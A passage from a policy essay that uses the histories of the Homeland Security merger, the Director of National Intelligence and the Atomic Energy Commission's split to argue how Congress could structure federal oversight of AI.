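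The public did not obviously suffer in the first years. GAO found stable or better results in seven of the eight programs it reviewed, and data for the eighth were not yet available. The Coast Guard saved 84.2% of mariners in distress in 2001 and 87.7% in 2003, although its search and rescue hours had fallen by 22%. But some of the measures were weak. The Coast Guard judged its fisheries work by the share of crews who were obeying the rules when it boarded their boats, which reveals little about the boats it did not board.

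### Was it the merger or the unfunded duties?

The Coast Guard's operating budget grew by 32% after inflation between 2001 and 2003, so the claim that agencies received duties without money does not fit it well. Some of the increase, however, was emergency money for the war in Iraq. Cuéllar accepts that the budget rose but argues that new security work and replacing old ships used up the increase.

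New duties can also displace an agency's older work without a merger. Cuéllar describes how Congress pressed the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, then part of the Treasury, to take on more gun investigations without matching resources. The bureau inspected 54.7% of licensed gun dealers in 1969 and 4.8% in 1998.

A move can even help an agency's older mission, because the effect depends on whether the new leadership wants that work done. In the late 1930s the Public Health Service belonged to the Treasury, where health was a low priority. President Franklin Roosevelt moved it into a new agency that gave health a higher priority.

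The Coast Guard evidence shows that new security duties crowded out older work, at least for a few years. Joining a department focused on terrorism probably also made environmental spending harder to restore. The same evidence gives much weaker support for the claim that Bush intended these effects, because the Coast Guard uses the same ships for rescue, fisheries and security, which gave him an ordinary reason to move the whole agency. Cuéllar's best reply is that the administration could still have left environmental regulation elsewhere. It split other agencies, leaving much of the authority over customs revenue at the Treasury and much of the plant and animal health service at Agriculture.

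Congress had also tried to prevent the harm through Section 888 of the 2002 law, which bars the secretary from substantially reducing any Coast Guard mission and requires the inspector general to review those missions every year. This may be one reason the older missions partly recovered. If so, an agency moved without such protection would face a greater risk than the Coast Guard did.

The clause has not stopped priorities from shifting. Military Times' *Coast Guard hurt drug interdiction by focusing on migrants, GAO says* (2026) reports that the hours the Coast Guard spent on stopping drug smugglers fell by 62% as it concentrated on migrants. Drug seizures dropped from 218 in 2021 to 112 in 2023. The Coast Guard also blamed more rescue work and more skillful smugglers, but GAO found that the Coast Guard's focus on migrants since August 2022 had affected its other missions.

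### FEMA before and after Hurricane Katrina

FEMA lost more standing than the Coast Guard did. It had been an independent agency since 1979, and President Bill Clinton had given its director cabinet rank. In 2003 it became part of a directorate in the new department, and its head, Michael Brown, became one of several under secretaries. The department also took over grants that helped states prepare for disasters and placed them in an office focused on terrorism. In July 2005 Secretary Michael Chertoff announced a plan to remove FEMA's remaining preparedness work.

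FEMA was short of staff and money. It had about 2,500 permanent positions before Katrina, and the Senate committee that investigated the response found that 15 to 20 percent of them had been vacant. Brown complained that the department had taken money from FEMA's budget, and Cuéllar also describes the agency's base budget as eroding.

Hurricane Katrina struck on August 29, 2005, and the levees around New Orleans failed. FEMA was slow to deliver supplies and buses, and officials disagreed about who was in charge. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, often dealt directly with the White House instead of going through his superior, Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff. Because the merger had put a department between FEMA and the White House, it is fair to blame the merger for some of the confusion.

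But FEMA might well have failed anyway. It had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent. Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans, and state and city officials had not arranged enough transport for people without cars. Brown had little experience in emergency management before he joined FEMA, but a president can just as easily appoint an inexperienced person to run an independent agency.

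The Coast Guard belonged to the same department as FEMA and, according to Cuéllar, it alone rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans. Membership in the department was clearly not enough to make an agency fail. However, the Coast Guard had kept its own chain of command and its missions, while FEMA had lost authority over preparedness and was short of staff. The merger probably made a weak response worse, but nobody can say by how much.

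Congress kept FEMA in the department but gave it more responsibility and independence. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 returned most preparedness work to FEMA, required its administrator to have experience in the field, and made the administrator the president's principal adviser on emergency management. It also restricted the secretary's power to reduce FEMA's mission or transfer its resources, much as section 888 had done for the Coast Guard. FEMA was still in the department when it earned much better reviews after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, which suggests that its powers and leadership mattered more than its location.

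FEMA is under strain again. It had 20,300 employees in June 2026, 22% fewer than in January 2025, according to *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (Frank, 2026). That total covers far more than permanent positions, so it can't be compared with the 2005 figure. GAO warned in August of "critically low staffing levels". Frank attributes the losses to firings, buyouts and a hiring freeze across the government, which could have affected an independent FEMA too.

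House Democrats claimed in a July 2026 report that the Trump administration had diverted disaster workers to support immigration enforcement, according to *Trump Under Fire for Diverting Disaster Relief Workers to Immigration Policing* (Ludwig, 2026). The report comes from the administration's opponents, but a secretary in charge of both disaster relief and immigration enforcement can order such a transfer more easily than the head of a separate disaster agency could.

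Some lawmakers want to reverse the 2002 decision. A pending House bill would take FEMA out of the department (Recamara 2026, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*). A committee approved the bill in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-July 2026 (Davidson 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*).

FEMA's new administrator, Cameron Hamilton, took office in August. He had led the agency briefly in 2025, until the administration fired him the day after he told Congress that FEMA should not be eliminated (Associated Press, *Trump's pick to lead the nation's embattled disaster relief agency faces questions*, 2026). In November 2026 he told a House panel that FEMA needed immediate and lasting reform but gave no details (News From The States, *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes*, 2026).

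### What the merger improved

Defenders of the merger point first to border inspections. Before 2003, a traveler arriving at an airport could meet an immigration inspector from the Justice Department, a customs inspector from the Treasury and a plant and animal inspector from the Agriculture Department, each with a separate chain of command. The merger put all three groups into Customs and Border Protection, where one officer could handle the first check and send difficult cases to specialists.

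A merger can solve this kind of problem. The inspectors worked in the same buildings, dealt with the same passengers and cargo, and needed each other's information. Putting them under one boss made it easier to share databases and move staff to crowded crossings.

Even here, some of the older work got less attention. Customs and Border Protection made terrorism its top priority, and Cuéllar reports that customs officials referred far fewer cases for prosecution over unpaid duties. He also doubts that the former Agriculture inspectors had much reason to keep emphasizing environmental work. Airport inspections may be faster but miss insects that destroy crops.

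Defenders of the merger also value having one secretary who answers for domestic security and one department for governors and police chiefs to call. These arrangements are convenient, but their effect on safety is hard to measure. The absence of another attack on the scale of September 11 does not show that the merger made the country safer, because the FBI, the CIA and the military also changed their work after 2001.

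### A selection test for AI

The example of the border inspectors suggests that, for each unit proposed for an AI merger, Congress should ask what share of the unit's work concerns AI and who will do the rest after it moves.

The testing center in the Commerce Department is an easy case because nearly all its work is on AI. Most other candidates are harder.

| Unit | Share of work on AI | Work that would need a home | Sensible choice |
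|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center | Nearly all | Very little, though it would need continued access to NIST's measurement experts | Could move whole |
| NIST, its parent agency | A small part | Standards for measurement, manufacturing and much else | Leave in place |
| The Food and Drug Administration's medical device reviewers | A minority | Judging whether devices of all kinds are safe for patients | Leave in place and lend AI specialists |
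| The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's defect investigators | A minority | Brakes, airbags and other ordinary faults | Leave in place and share incident reports |

The share should be measured in staff time and money. The Coast Guard's ship hours left out most of its safety inspectors' work, and a count of AI products reviewed could mislead in the same way, since one difficult review may take longer than 20 simple ones.

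It also matters whether a unit's AI work can be separated from its other work. Suppose a unit of 200 employees does the equivalent of 30 full-time jobs on AI. If 30 people do all of that work and nothing else, Congress can transfer them and leave the other 170 where they are. But if 60 people each spend half their time on AI, transferring them would also take away 30 jobs' worth of other work, just as moving a Coast Guard cutter takes away a rescue ship. In that case it is usually better to leave the unit where it is and require it to share what it learns.

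If Congress moves a mixed unit anyway, it should first record how much the unit spends on each duty, and the yearly reviews should compare spending on the same duties. The law should name an official responsible for the non-AI work and restrict the new boss's power to cut it, as section 888 does. It should also fund both the AI oversight and the non-AI work. If a bill's sponsors say it will add AI oversight at no extra cost, they should have to identify the work that will stop.

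The same applies to an office that is not merged. Trump's June 2026 order gave agencies new AI security work to do within their existing budgets. If a sector regulator has to supply ten of its engineers for that work and cannot replace them, its ordinary inspections will suffer.

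## Giving a coordinator authority over other agencies: the Director of National Intelligence

The Homeland Security merger had left out the FBI and the CIA, so in 2004 Congress tried another way to make the intelligence agencies share what they knew. It created a Director of National Intelligence with some power over the agencies' money, information and leaders. Most of the agencies also still answered to a cabinet secretary, and much of the office's history concerns disputes between the director and a secretary or the CIA.

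### What the 9/11 Commission found and proposed

The 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan panel set up by Congress, reported in July 2004. One of its main examples concerned two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In January 2000 the CIA tracked al-Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia and knew he had a US visa. In March it learned that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put either man on a watchlist until late August 2001, and the FBI was still looking for them on September 11.

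The 9/11 Commission concluded that no official had been in charge of the case across all the agencies. The Director of Central Intelligence formally led the intelligence community, but also ran the CIA and advised the president, and the Defense Department controlled roughly 80% of the intelligence budget. In December 1998, Director George Tenet wrote in a memo that the country was at war with Osama bin Laden's network and that the agencies should spare no resources. The commission found that the memo had little effect.

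The 9/11 Commission proposed a national intelligence director inside the Executive Office of the President, who would receive the intelligence agencies' money from Congress and submit nominations for their heads. It also proposed a national counterterrorism center to analyze all intelligence on terrorism and plan joint operations.

### The powers Congress granted in 2004

President Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on December 17, 2004. The act created the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and gave the director several powers, each with limits. The DNI needs Senate confirmation, cannot also run the CIA and, contrary to the 9/11 Commission's advice, works outside the Executive Office of the President.

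| Power | What the director may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Determine the yearly budget proposal for the National Intelligence Program | Only takes part in preparing the separate budget for military intelligence |
| Moving money | Shift program funds to a higher priority, with the approval of the White House budget office | Above a set amount, needs the consent of the department that loses the money |
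| Moving staff | Send up to 100 people to a new joint center in its first year | Other transfers last at most two years and follow procedures worked out with the departments |
| Appointments | Recommend a CIA director to the president, and block a department's choice for several other posts | Cannot dismiss the head of any agency |
| Information | See all national intelligence that any federal agency collects | The president or another law can make exceptions |

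The director's budget power covers the National Intelligence Program, for which the administration requested $81.9 billion for fiscal 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). But the director has much less power to move funds after Congress approves them. Without a department's consent, each year the director can take less than $150 million from it, and that must also be less than 5% of its share of the program. A department with $2 billion in the program could therefore lose just under $100 million, and one with $10 billion could lose just under $150 million, or 1.5%.

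The departments also hold the money. Under the U.S. Code (2018), their comptrollers must release or transfer program funds "in an expeditious manner", and the director can audit how agencies carry out the program. If a comptroller disobeys, the director must inform the president and Congress but cannot discipline the comptroller.

The director's power over appointments varies by post. A department needs the director's concurrence to fill some jobs, such as head of the National Security Agency (NSA), but only has to consult the director on others, such as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (Congressional Research Service, 2023). According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the director can also approve what the agencies collect and resolve conflicts between their requests, and makes the decisions on major intelligence purchases. However, the director shares the purchasing decisions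 for Defense Department programs.

### Three turf conflicts

#### The Pentagon and the drafting of the law

In October 2004, the Senate voted 96 to 2 for a bill that gave the new director strong control over intelligence budgets. Its sponsors, Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Joseph Lieberman, wanted to avoid creating another leader as weak as the old Director of Central Intelligence. The House passed a version that left more power with the defense secretary.

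The dispute was mainly about the NSA and the agencies that run spy satellites and analyze their images. These agencies serve the president, but soldiers in combat also rely on them. Duncan Hunter, the California Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, argued that a commander should not depend on an official outside the military chain of command. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the agencies' budgets to keep passing through the defense secretary, and he supported the House position in a letter to Hunter.

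On November 20 House Speaker Dennis Hastert put off a vote on the compromise bill because two committee chairmen, Hunter and James Sensenbrenner, opposed it. Sensenbrenner objected over immigration and Hunter over military intelligence. The White House resolved Hunter's objections in early December by agreeing to a new clause. As printed in the U.S. Code, it requires the president to issue guidelines for using the director's powers in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads. Hunter then supported the bill, and both houses passed it within days.

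The Pentagon had won most of what it wanted. The clause preserved the defense secretary's existing authority over the defense agencies, which was the deciding legal power. Hunter could insist on the clause because Hastert would not hold a vote without his support.

The clause does not specify when an order from the director goes too far, so any secretary who disliked an order could say that it did. President Bush reduced this problem in 2008 by amending the executive order that governs intelligence work. Under the amendment, agencies had to carry out the director's directives, and departments bore the burden of appealing. A department head who thought a directive unlawful had to take the objection to the director, the National Security Council or the president.

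#### The CIA and its station chiefs

The CIA does not belong to a department, so the clause did not protect it. The 2004 law also made the CIA director responsible for coordinating relations with foreign intelligence services "under the direction of" the DNI. The DNI should therefore have found it easier to win a dispute with the CIA.

In May 2009 the Director of National Intelligence, Dennis Blair, issued a directive claiming the right to choose his representative in each foreign country. The representative would usually be the CIA's station chief, its senior officer there. But in a country where American intelligence work was mainly eavesdropping, Blair might prefer somebody from the NSA. The day after Blair issued the directive, CIA Director Leon Panetta told his staff to disregard it. The CIA argued that a second representative would confuse foreign intelligence services about whom to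 deal with.

The two men could not agree, and the White House took until November to decide. It ruled that the station chiefs would be the director's representatives everywhere. Blair left office the following May at President Barack Obama's request.

The CIA won, in a decision that depended on the president's authority over both officials. The text of the law favored Blair, but he could not dismiss Panetta or enforce the directive himself. Obama's advisers also had good reason to listen to the CIA because it carried out the president's covert operations.

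Another argument in July 2026 also ended in the CIA's favor. *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*, by Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, describes a heated dispute between acting director Bill Pulte and CIA Director John Ratcliffe over how much to black out in documents on the 2020 election. Pulte wanted to release more of the text but backed down and began deferring to Ratcliffe.

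#### The counterterrorism center and Homeland Security

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 required the new department to receive and analyze intelligence about terrorist threats to the United States. Before the department had absorbed most of its agencies, President Bush announced a separate center to do much the same work. The Terrorist Threat Integration Center opened in May 2003 under the Director of Central Intelligence, with analysts on loan from several agencies.

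The department's intelligence office was in a poor position to compete because it had only about two dozen analysts in June 2003 and lacked secure space for more. Senators from both parties asked which of the two bodies was responsible for what. In April 2004 the officials in charge replied in writing that the center had the main role in analyzing terrorism, except purely domestic terrorism.

Congress made that division law in December. It named the center's successor, the National Counterterrorism Center, the government's "primary organization" for analyzing intelligence on terrorism and placed it under the new director. The Homeland Security office kept its legal duties but increasingly concentrated on passing threat information to state and local police. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the National Counterterrorism Center had more than 1,000 staff at its largest.

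The counterterrorism center won because of a presidential decision and then the statute that named it as the lead. This was the only one of the three conflicts where Congress said in advance which side should win. Both bodies still studied threats inside the country, but their later disputes were over smaller matters, such as who could send warnings to local police.

In August 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed a bill that would limit the center to international terrorism and the Homeland Security office to work linked to foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

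### How the office performed

Within four months of the law's signing, *Director of National Intelligence* (Best, Cumming and Masse 2005) noted that some observers questioned whether the director had enough authority to manage the agencies.

The office's own inspector general criticized its performance in its first years in a November 2008 report. Many employees, including senior ones, could not clearly explain what the office was for. Agencies' computer systems often could not exchange information, and officials who protected their turf faced few if any consequences. The report is credible partly because it came from inside the office, although it relied heavily on interviews and could not measure how much conditions had changed since 2004.

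Some of these were ordinary management failures, which more legal power would not have fixed. Moore cites a 2011 study by the Partnership for Public Service and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which found that leaders of reorganizations sometimes neglect basic management, especially at Homeland Security and in the director's office.

#### The Christmas Day bombing attempt

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian trained by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. His father had warned US officials in Nigeria about him five weeks earlier. The government also had intelligence that the branch was preparing an attack and had a Nigerian recruit.

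In its May 2010 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee counted 14 points of failure. The State Department did not revoke Abdulmutallab's visa, the CIA did not circulate some of its information until after the attack, and analysts at several agencies did not connect the reports they had. The committee found that the counterterrorism center was not organized well enough to do its job, and that no agency considered itself responsible for following every threat.

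This failure differed from the one in 2001 because analysts at the center could see most of the important reports. The reforms had probably improved sharing. But nobody had a clear duty to pursue a vague warning until it was resolved. The center later set up teams to do that.

The case weakens the claim that the director's office failed mainly because it lacked authority. Congress had already given the center primary responsibility for terrorism analysis, and no one needed a cabinet secretary's permission to compare two reports. Lack of authority was still part of the problem, because the law barred the center from directing operations and so it could not have ordered another agency to follow a lead.

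#### Information sharing and joint assignments

The office can claim some practical gains. Analysts from different agencies got shared online workspaces, including Intellipedia, an internal encyclopedia they could all edit. A 2009 directive gave agencies a "responsibility to provide" information to colleagues who needed it, which reversed the old presumption that the person asking had to prove a need to know.

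The director also made it normal for officers to spend a year or more working outside their home agency. The 2004 law called for rules making such service a condition of promotion to some senior posts, as a 1986 law had done for military officers. The director issued the policy in 2006, but it took until 2007 to settle the details with the cabinet secretaries whose employees it covered.

These changes dealt directly with the problem the commission had found, but their effect on security is hard to measure. Counts of completed assignments or shared documents don't show whether analysts catch more plots. New technology would probably have increased sharing somewhat even without a director.

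### An added layer or too little authority?

Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has long argued that the office became a bloated bureaucracy. He proposed capping it at 650 full-time employees, compared with past levels of roughly 1,600 to 2,000, according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. John Sipher, a former CIA officer who wants to dismantle the office, argues that it gives politicians another place to slant intelligence to fit a partisan story.

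Defenders say the office does work nobody else would do. Mike Casey, who used to run its counterintelligence center, told Lillis and colleagues that it handles "unsexy, important things". For example, it sets the security standards for classified rooms so that people from different agencies can work in the same building. It can also combine foreign and domestic intelligence in ways that other agencies cannot. But Mike McConnell, the second director, complained that despite his title he had mostly the powers of a coordinator.

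Both sides may be right. An official who cannot give orders has to persuade, which requires meetings, working groups and reports, and staff to handle them. The agencies then see a large office that takes up a lot of their time and decides little. Casey himself accepts that some parts had grown too big.

The two sides mainly disagree about what would happen without the office. If it only adds a layer of bureaucracy, the agencies should cooperate about as well after deep cuts to it. But if its work is necessary, the cuts should leave gaps that another agency has to fill. The cuts since 2025 provide a test of these predictions, though a poorly controlled one.

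### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would cut the office by about 40%. It had around 2,000 people when Trump returned to office that January, and more than 500 had left by the time she announced the cut. When she left in June 2026 it had about 1,300, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). That is a cut of about 35%, although Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, put it at about 40%. The exact numbers are classified.

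Trump then made Pulte, a federal housing regulator, the acting director and asked him to start removing more people. The 2004 law requires anyone nominated as director to have extensive national security expertise. Pulte had none, but he was never nominated for the permanent post. By late July the office was little more than half its original size.

Most of the people cut that summer kept a government job, because much of the office's staff is on loan from the CIA and other agencies and Pulte could send them back. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) reports that he fired six people and returned 45 in his first round of cuts. A source told the network that the people removed had no tasks or outdated ones, which supports Cotton's view of the office.

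The loss of about 20 people from the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments on major questions, is harder to describe as trimming. Those who left included the senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe. A US official told Lillis and colleagues that the council was "severely understaffed" and that officers who once wanted a posting to the director's office now avoided it, so the cuts also damaged the system of joint assignments.

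Jay Clayton, who became director on August 3, has partly changed course. Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, relays a New York Times report that Clayton wants to return the office to traditional work, such as coordinating the 18 intelligence agencies. He closed a team that Gabbard had created to declassify old files. He has also asked back some of the officers who were sent home, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). This is some evidence that the cuts went too far, although a new director might want more staff in any case.

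#### Proposals to shrink or abolish it

Trump said in June 2026 that he might want to terminate the director's office (CBS News, *Trump says he wants Bill Pulte to "start the process" of shrinking intelligence office*, 2026). Only Congress can do that, because it created the office by law. Lawmakers have so far made smaller changes. The intelligence law enacted in December 2025 closed the director's Office of Engagement and required a plan for "optimized staffing" (table of contents, Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025).

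The committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would go further, abolishing several of the office's councils and units and moving the National Intelligence University's functions to the Defense Department's university. The House committee's version would instead add a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Neither bill would abolish the director's position.

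A statute protected the office from abolition but not from staff cuts. Gabbard and Pulte removed close to half of its staff, while the director's legal powers stayed largely the same.

### Powers that a coordinator of AI oversight would need

A coordinator of AI oversight would face much the same difficulty as the intelligence director. Medical device reviewers, Commerce Department testers, NSA specialists and Justice Department prosecutors all have their own superiors, budgets and legal duties. The Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton also leads, has few of the powers it would need to direct them.

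| Power | What an AI coordinator would need | Does the Force hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | A say in each agency's budget request for AI work, and the right to move a limited sum quickly | No |
| Data held by agencies | Access to every agency's test results and incident reports | Partly. The president can tell agencies to share, within existing law |
| Data held by companies | A legal right to demand records, with a penalty for refusal | No. It has told AI labs to report incidents but cannot punish silence |
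| Appointments | A veto over who leads AI testing and enforcement in each agency | No. Its members can only advise the president |
| Tie-breaking | Decisions that bind the agencies unless the president reverses them | No. It can only take a dispute to the president or the chief of staff |
| Staff | Permanent employees of its own as well as people on loan | None announced |

Some members of the Force do have legal powers through their regular jobs, but those powers cover only part of AI oversight. As intelligence director, Clayton helps set the budget of the NSA, which runs its own AI security center, but he has no such influence over the Commerce Department's testing center or the Food and Drug Administration. The arrangement also depends on who holds which job, so a new intelligence director might not lead the Force.

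Clayton could not use his regular post to demand a company's records either. The Senate committee's bill would state that the director has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers. There are good reasons to keep such powers from the head of the spy agencies, and those reasons also favor giving the job of coordinating AI oversight to somebody else.

Congress can also give a coordinator a say in a decision without the power to block it. The same bill would require the intelligence director to analyze the risks of exporting AI technology at least 90 days before the commerce secretary grants a license. The secretary would have to wait for the analysis but could then ignore it. That may be enough when the problem is missing information, but it would not settle a real disagreement between two agencies.

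Suppose the Commerce Department's testers want to warn other companies about a flaw in a new model, and the NSA wants to keep the flaw secret while it investigates. The Force could discuss the matter for weeks, and Blair and Panetta's dispute lasted from May to November. A statute could instead let the coordinator decide within five days and give either agency another five to appeal to the president. If the president did nothing, the coordinator's decision would stand. The law should also list any decisions the coordinator cannot make, such as whether to prosecute a company, because a general promise to respect every department's authority would invite agencies to object each time.

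## Separating regulation from promotion: the Department of Energy

A coordinator deals with disputes between agencies, but a single agency can also have conflicting duties. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and decide whether those plants were safe. Congress split the AEC in 1974 and moved the promotional half into the new Department of Energy in 1977. An AI agency would have the same conflict if it both helped developers build models and decided whether they could release them.

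### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to make more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

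A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, describes the AEC's response. In June its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The AEC refused to show the panel's report to Michigan's governor, and offered it to the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy only if the committee would keep it secret. In August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily approve a permit with safety questions still open, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

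This is good evidence of a conflict of duties, because a commissioner gave promotion as the reason for relaxing the usual safety standard. In the AEC's defense, its own staff was more optimistic than the panel, and the company still had to answer the safety questions before it could operate the plant. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, after a loose metal plate blocked the coolant. The plate was part of a late safety addition, and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped, so the accident does not clearly prove the panel right.

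Congress considered separate agencies at the time. Committee staff advised against them, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. Instead, a 1957 law gave the expert panel a permanent legal basis, made its reports on license applications public and required public hearings.

The AEC continued to hide bad news. In late 1970 and early 1971, its researchers tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the result cast doubt on the calculations behind existing designs. The AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and withheld information from its oversight committee. It had also diverted money from safety research on existing reactors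 to the breeder program.

The AEC's regulatory staff was willing to restrict the industry. Its new limits took the failed tests into account and could force some plants to run at lower power, and in 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases by a factor of about 100. In the NRC's account, the AEC considered growth more urgent than safety, but not more important.

The AEC's regulatory staff was also overworked. Between 1965 and 1970 it grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. In *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". In 1969 regulation received $9 million of the $239 million (about 4%) that the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors. By 1974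 it received $54 million of $386 million (14%).

### The split of 1974

The 1973 oil embargo gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power different reasons to want a separate agency to regulate it. President Richard Nixon asked for one partly to speed up licensing, while critics wanted a regulator that did not also promote the industry.

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, which split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) into two agencies. Both opened on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission*, an official history of the breakup (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's laboratories and nuclear weapons program.

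The Senate committee also wanted the regulator to have its own researchers. Under the original bill, the NRC would have had to rely on the research agency's staff or outside contractors for safety studies. The committee thought this would leave the separation incomplete, because the regulator would depend on the promoter's experts to tell it whether a reactor was safe.

Nearly all of the NRC's staff came from the AEC, so the new agency could still have old habits. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

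### Building the department in 1977

Congress had also set up an Energy Resources Council in 1974 to coordinate policy among the agencies. The interior secretary chaired it, and the head of the Federal Energy Administration, which managed fuel supplies and prices, was only a member. According to a Department of Energy history, staff at the Federal Energy Administration were disappointed when the secretary gave an automobile efficiency program to the Department of Transportation without fully explaining the decision to them.

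President Jimmy Carter proposed a full department in 1977. In the *Department of Energy Organization Act* (1977), Congress found that responsibility for energy was "fragmented in many departments and agencies" and needed to be brought together in one. The department opened that October, taking over the Federal Energy Administration, the research agency, the Federal Power Commission's work, the weapons laboratories and programs from other departments. The act expressly left nuclear regulation with the NRC, so the merger preserved the 1974 split.

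Cohen and colleagues, who stressed presidential control in their account of Homeland Security, think the Department of Energy also reflected a president's wish for more control over administration. The treatment of the Federal Power Commission fits that view, because Carter wanted to give the secretary much of the power over energy prices, though Congress insisted on a commission.

#### A commission inside the department

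The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), part of the Department of Energy, regulates interstate electricity transmission and natural gas pipelines. Neither the energy secretary nor the secretary's staff can direct its members or overturn its decisions. It has five members, with no more than three from one party, as EBSCO's *U.S. Congress Creates the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* explains.

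The secretary can propose a rule to FERC, set a reasonable deadline for action and argue a position in its proceedings. FERC must consider the proposal, but it makes the final decision.

In 2017 Energy Secretary Rick Perry used this authority to propose higher payments for power plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site, which would have helped coal and nuclear plants. FERC rejected the proposal unanimously in January 2018, although President Trump had appointed four of its five members.

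In a more recent case involving AI, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC in October 2025 to write rules, by the end of April 2026, for connecting data centers and other large users to the grid. In June, FERC told regional grid operators to fix their own rules, which was less than the administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) still applauded the decision.

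The two cases show that a regulator can share a department with a promoter if the law gives the regulator the final decision. Neither case tests how FERC would respond to a president willing to fire its members.

### The fuel shortage of 1979

The department was about 15 months old when a revolution stopped Iran's oil exports in late December 1978. GAO's *Iranian Oil Cutoff* (1979) estimated that the cutoff and other events reduced US supplies by 600,000 to 700,000 barrels a day in the first four months of 1979, or 3% to 4% of consumption. Drivers in some states waited for hours to buy gasoline.

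GAO called the department's response "ad hoc, fragmented, and not guided by any overall plan". In March, officials urged refiners to limit purchases on the spot market, where oil is sold for immediate delivery. In May, they indicated that some companies might need to buy there. The department had almost no data on fuel held by wholesalers and distributors, which bought about 45% of refiners' gasoline.

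The department also ran a program that required suppliers to divide gasoline among their customers according to past purchases, so fuel did not necessarily go where people now needed it. GAO's *Gasoline Allocation* (1980) described poor staffing, outdated emergency plans and unclear guidance to the states. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Department of Energy gasoline-allocation program*, concluded that the program had failed and may have made gas lines longer.

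The Justice and Energy Departments disagreed about what had caused the shortage. According to an article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, the Justice Department found that the way oil companies managed their stocks played no significant role, while the Energy Department blamed it for two-thirds of the shortage.

The allocation program dated from the 1973 embargo, before the merger, and the Federal Energy Administration would probably have run it badly too. But gathering the energy agencies in one department was supposed to produce a coordinated policy, and it did not do so in the department's first emergency. GAO had recommended a specific emergency plan in October 1978, and the department had done little about it. President Ronald Reagan ended the remaining oil price and allocation controls in January 1981, which removed the program's flaws without another reorganization.

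### The weapons laboratories

The 1974 split gave commercial reactors a separate regulator but left the weapons plants largely self-regulated, first under the research agency and then under the Department of Energy. The same organization set production targets, owned the plants and judged whether they were safe.

The plants caused enormous contamination. The Hanford site in Washington State, which made plutonium, discharged more than 400 billion gallons of contaminated liquid into the ground. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, lost or could not account for about 2 million pounds of mercury. In 1989 FBI and environmental agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Its operator, Rockwell International, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

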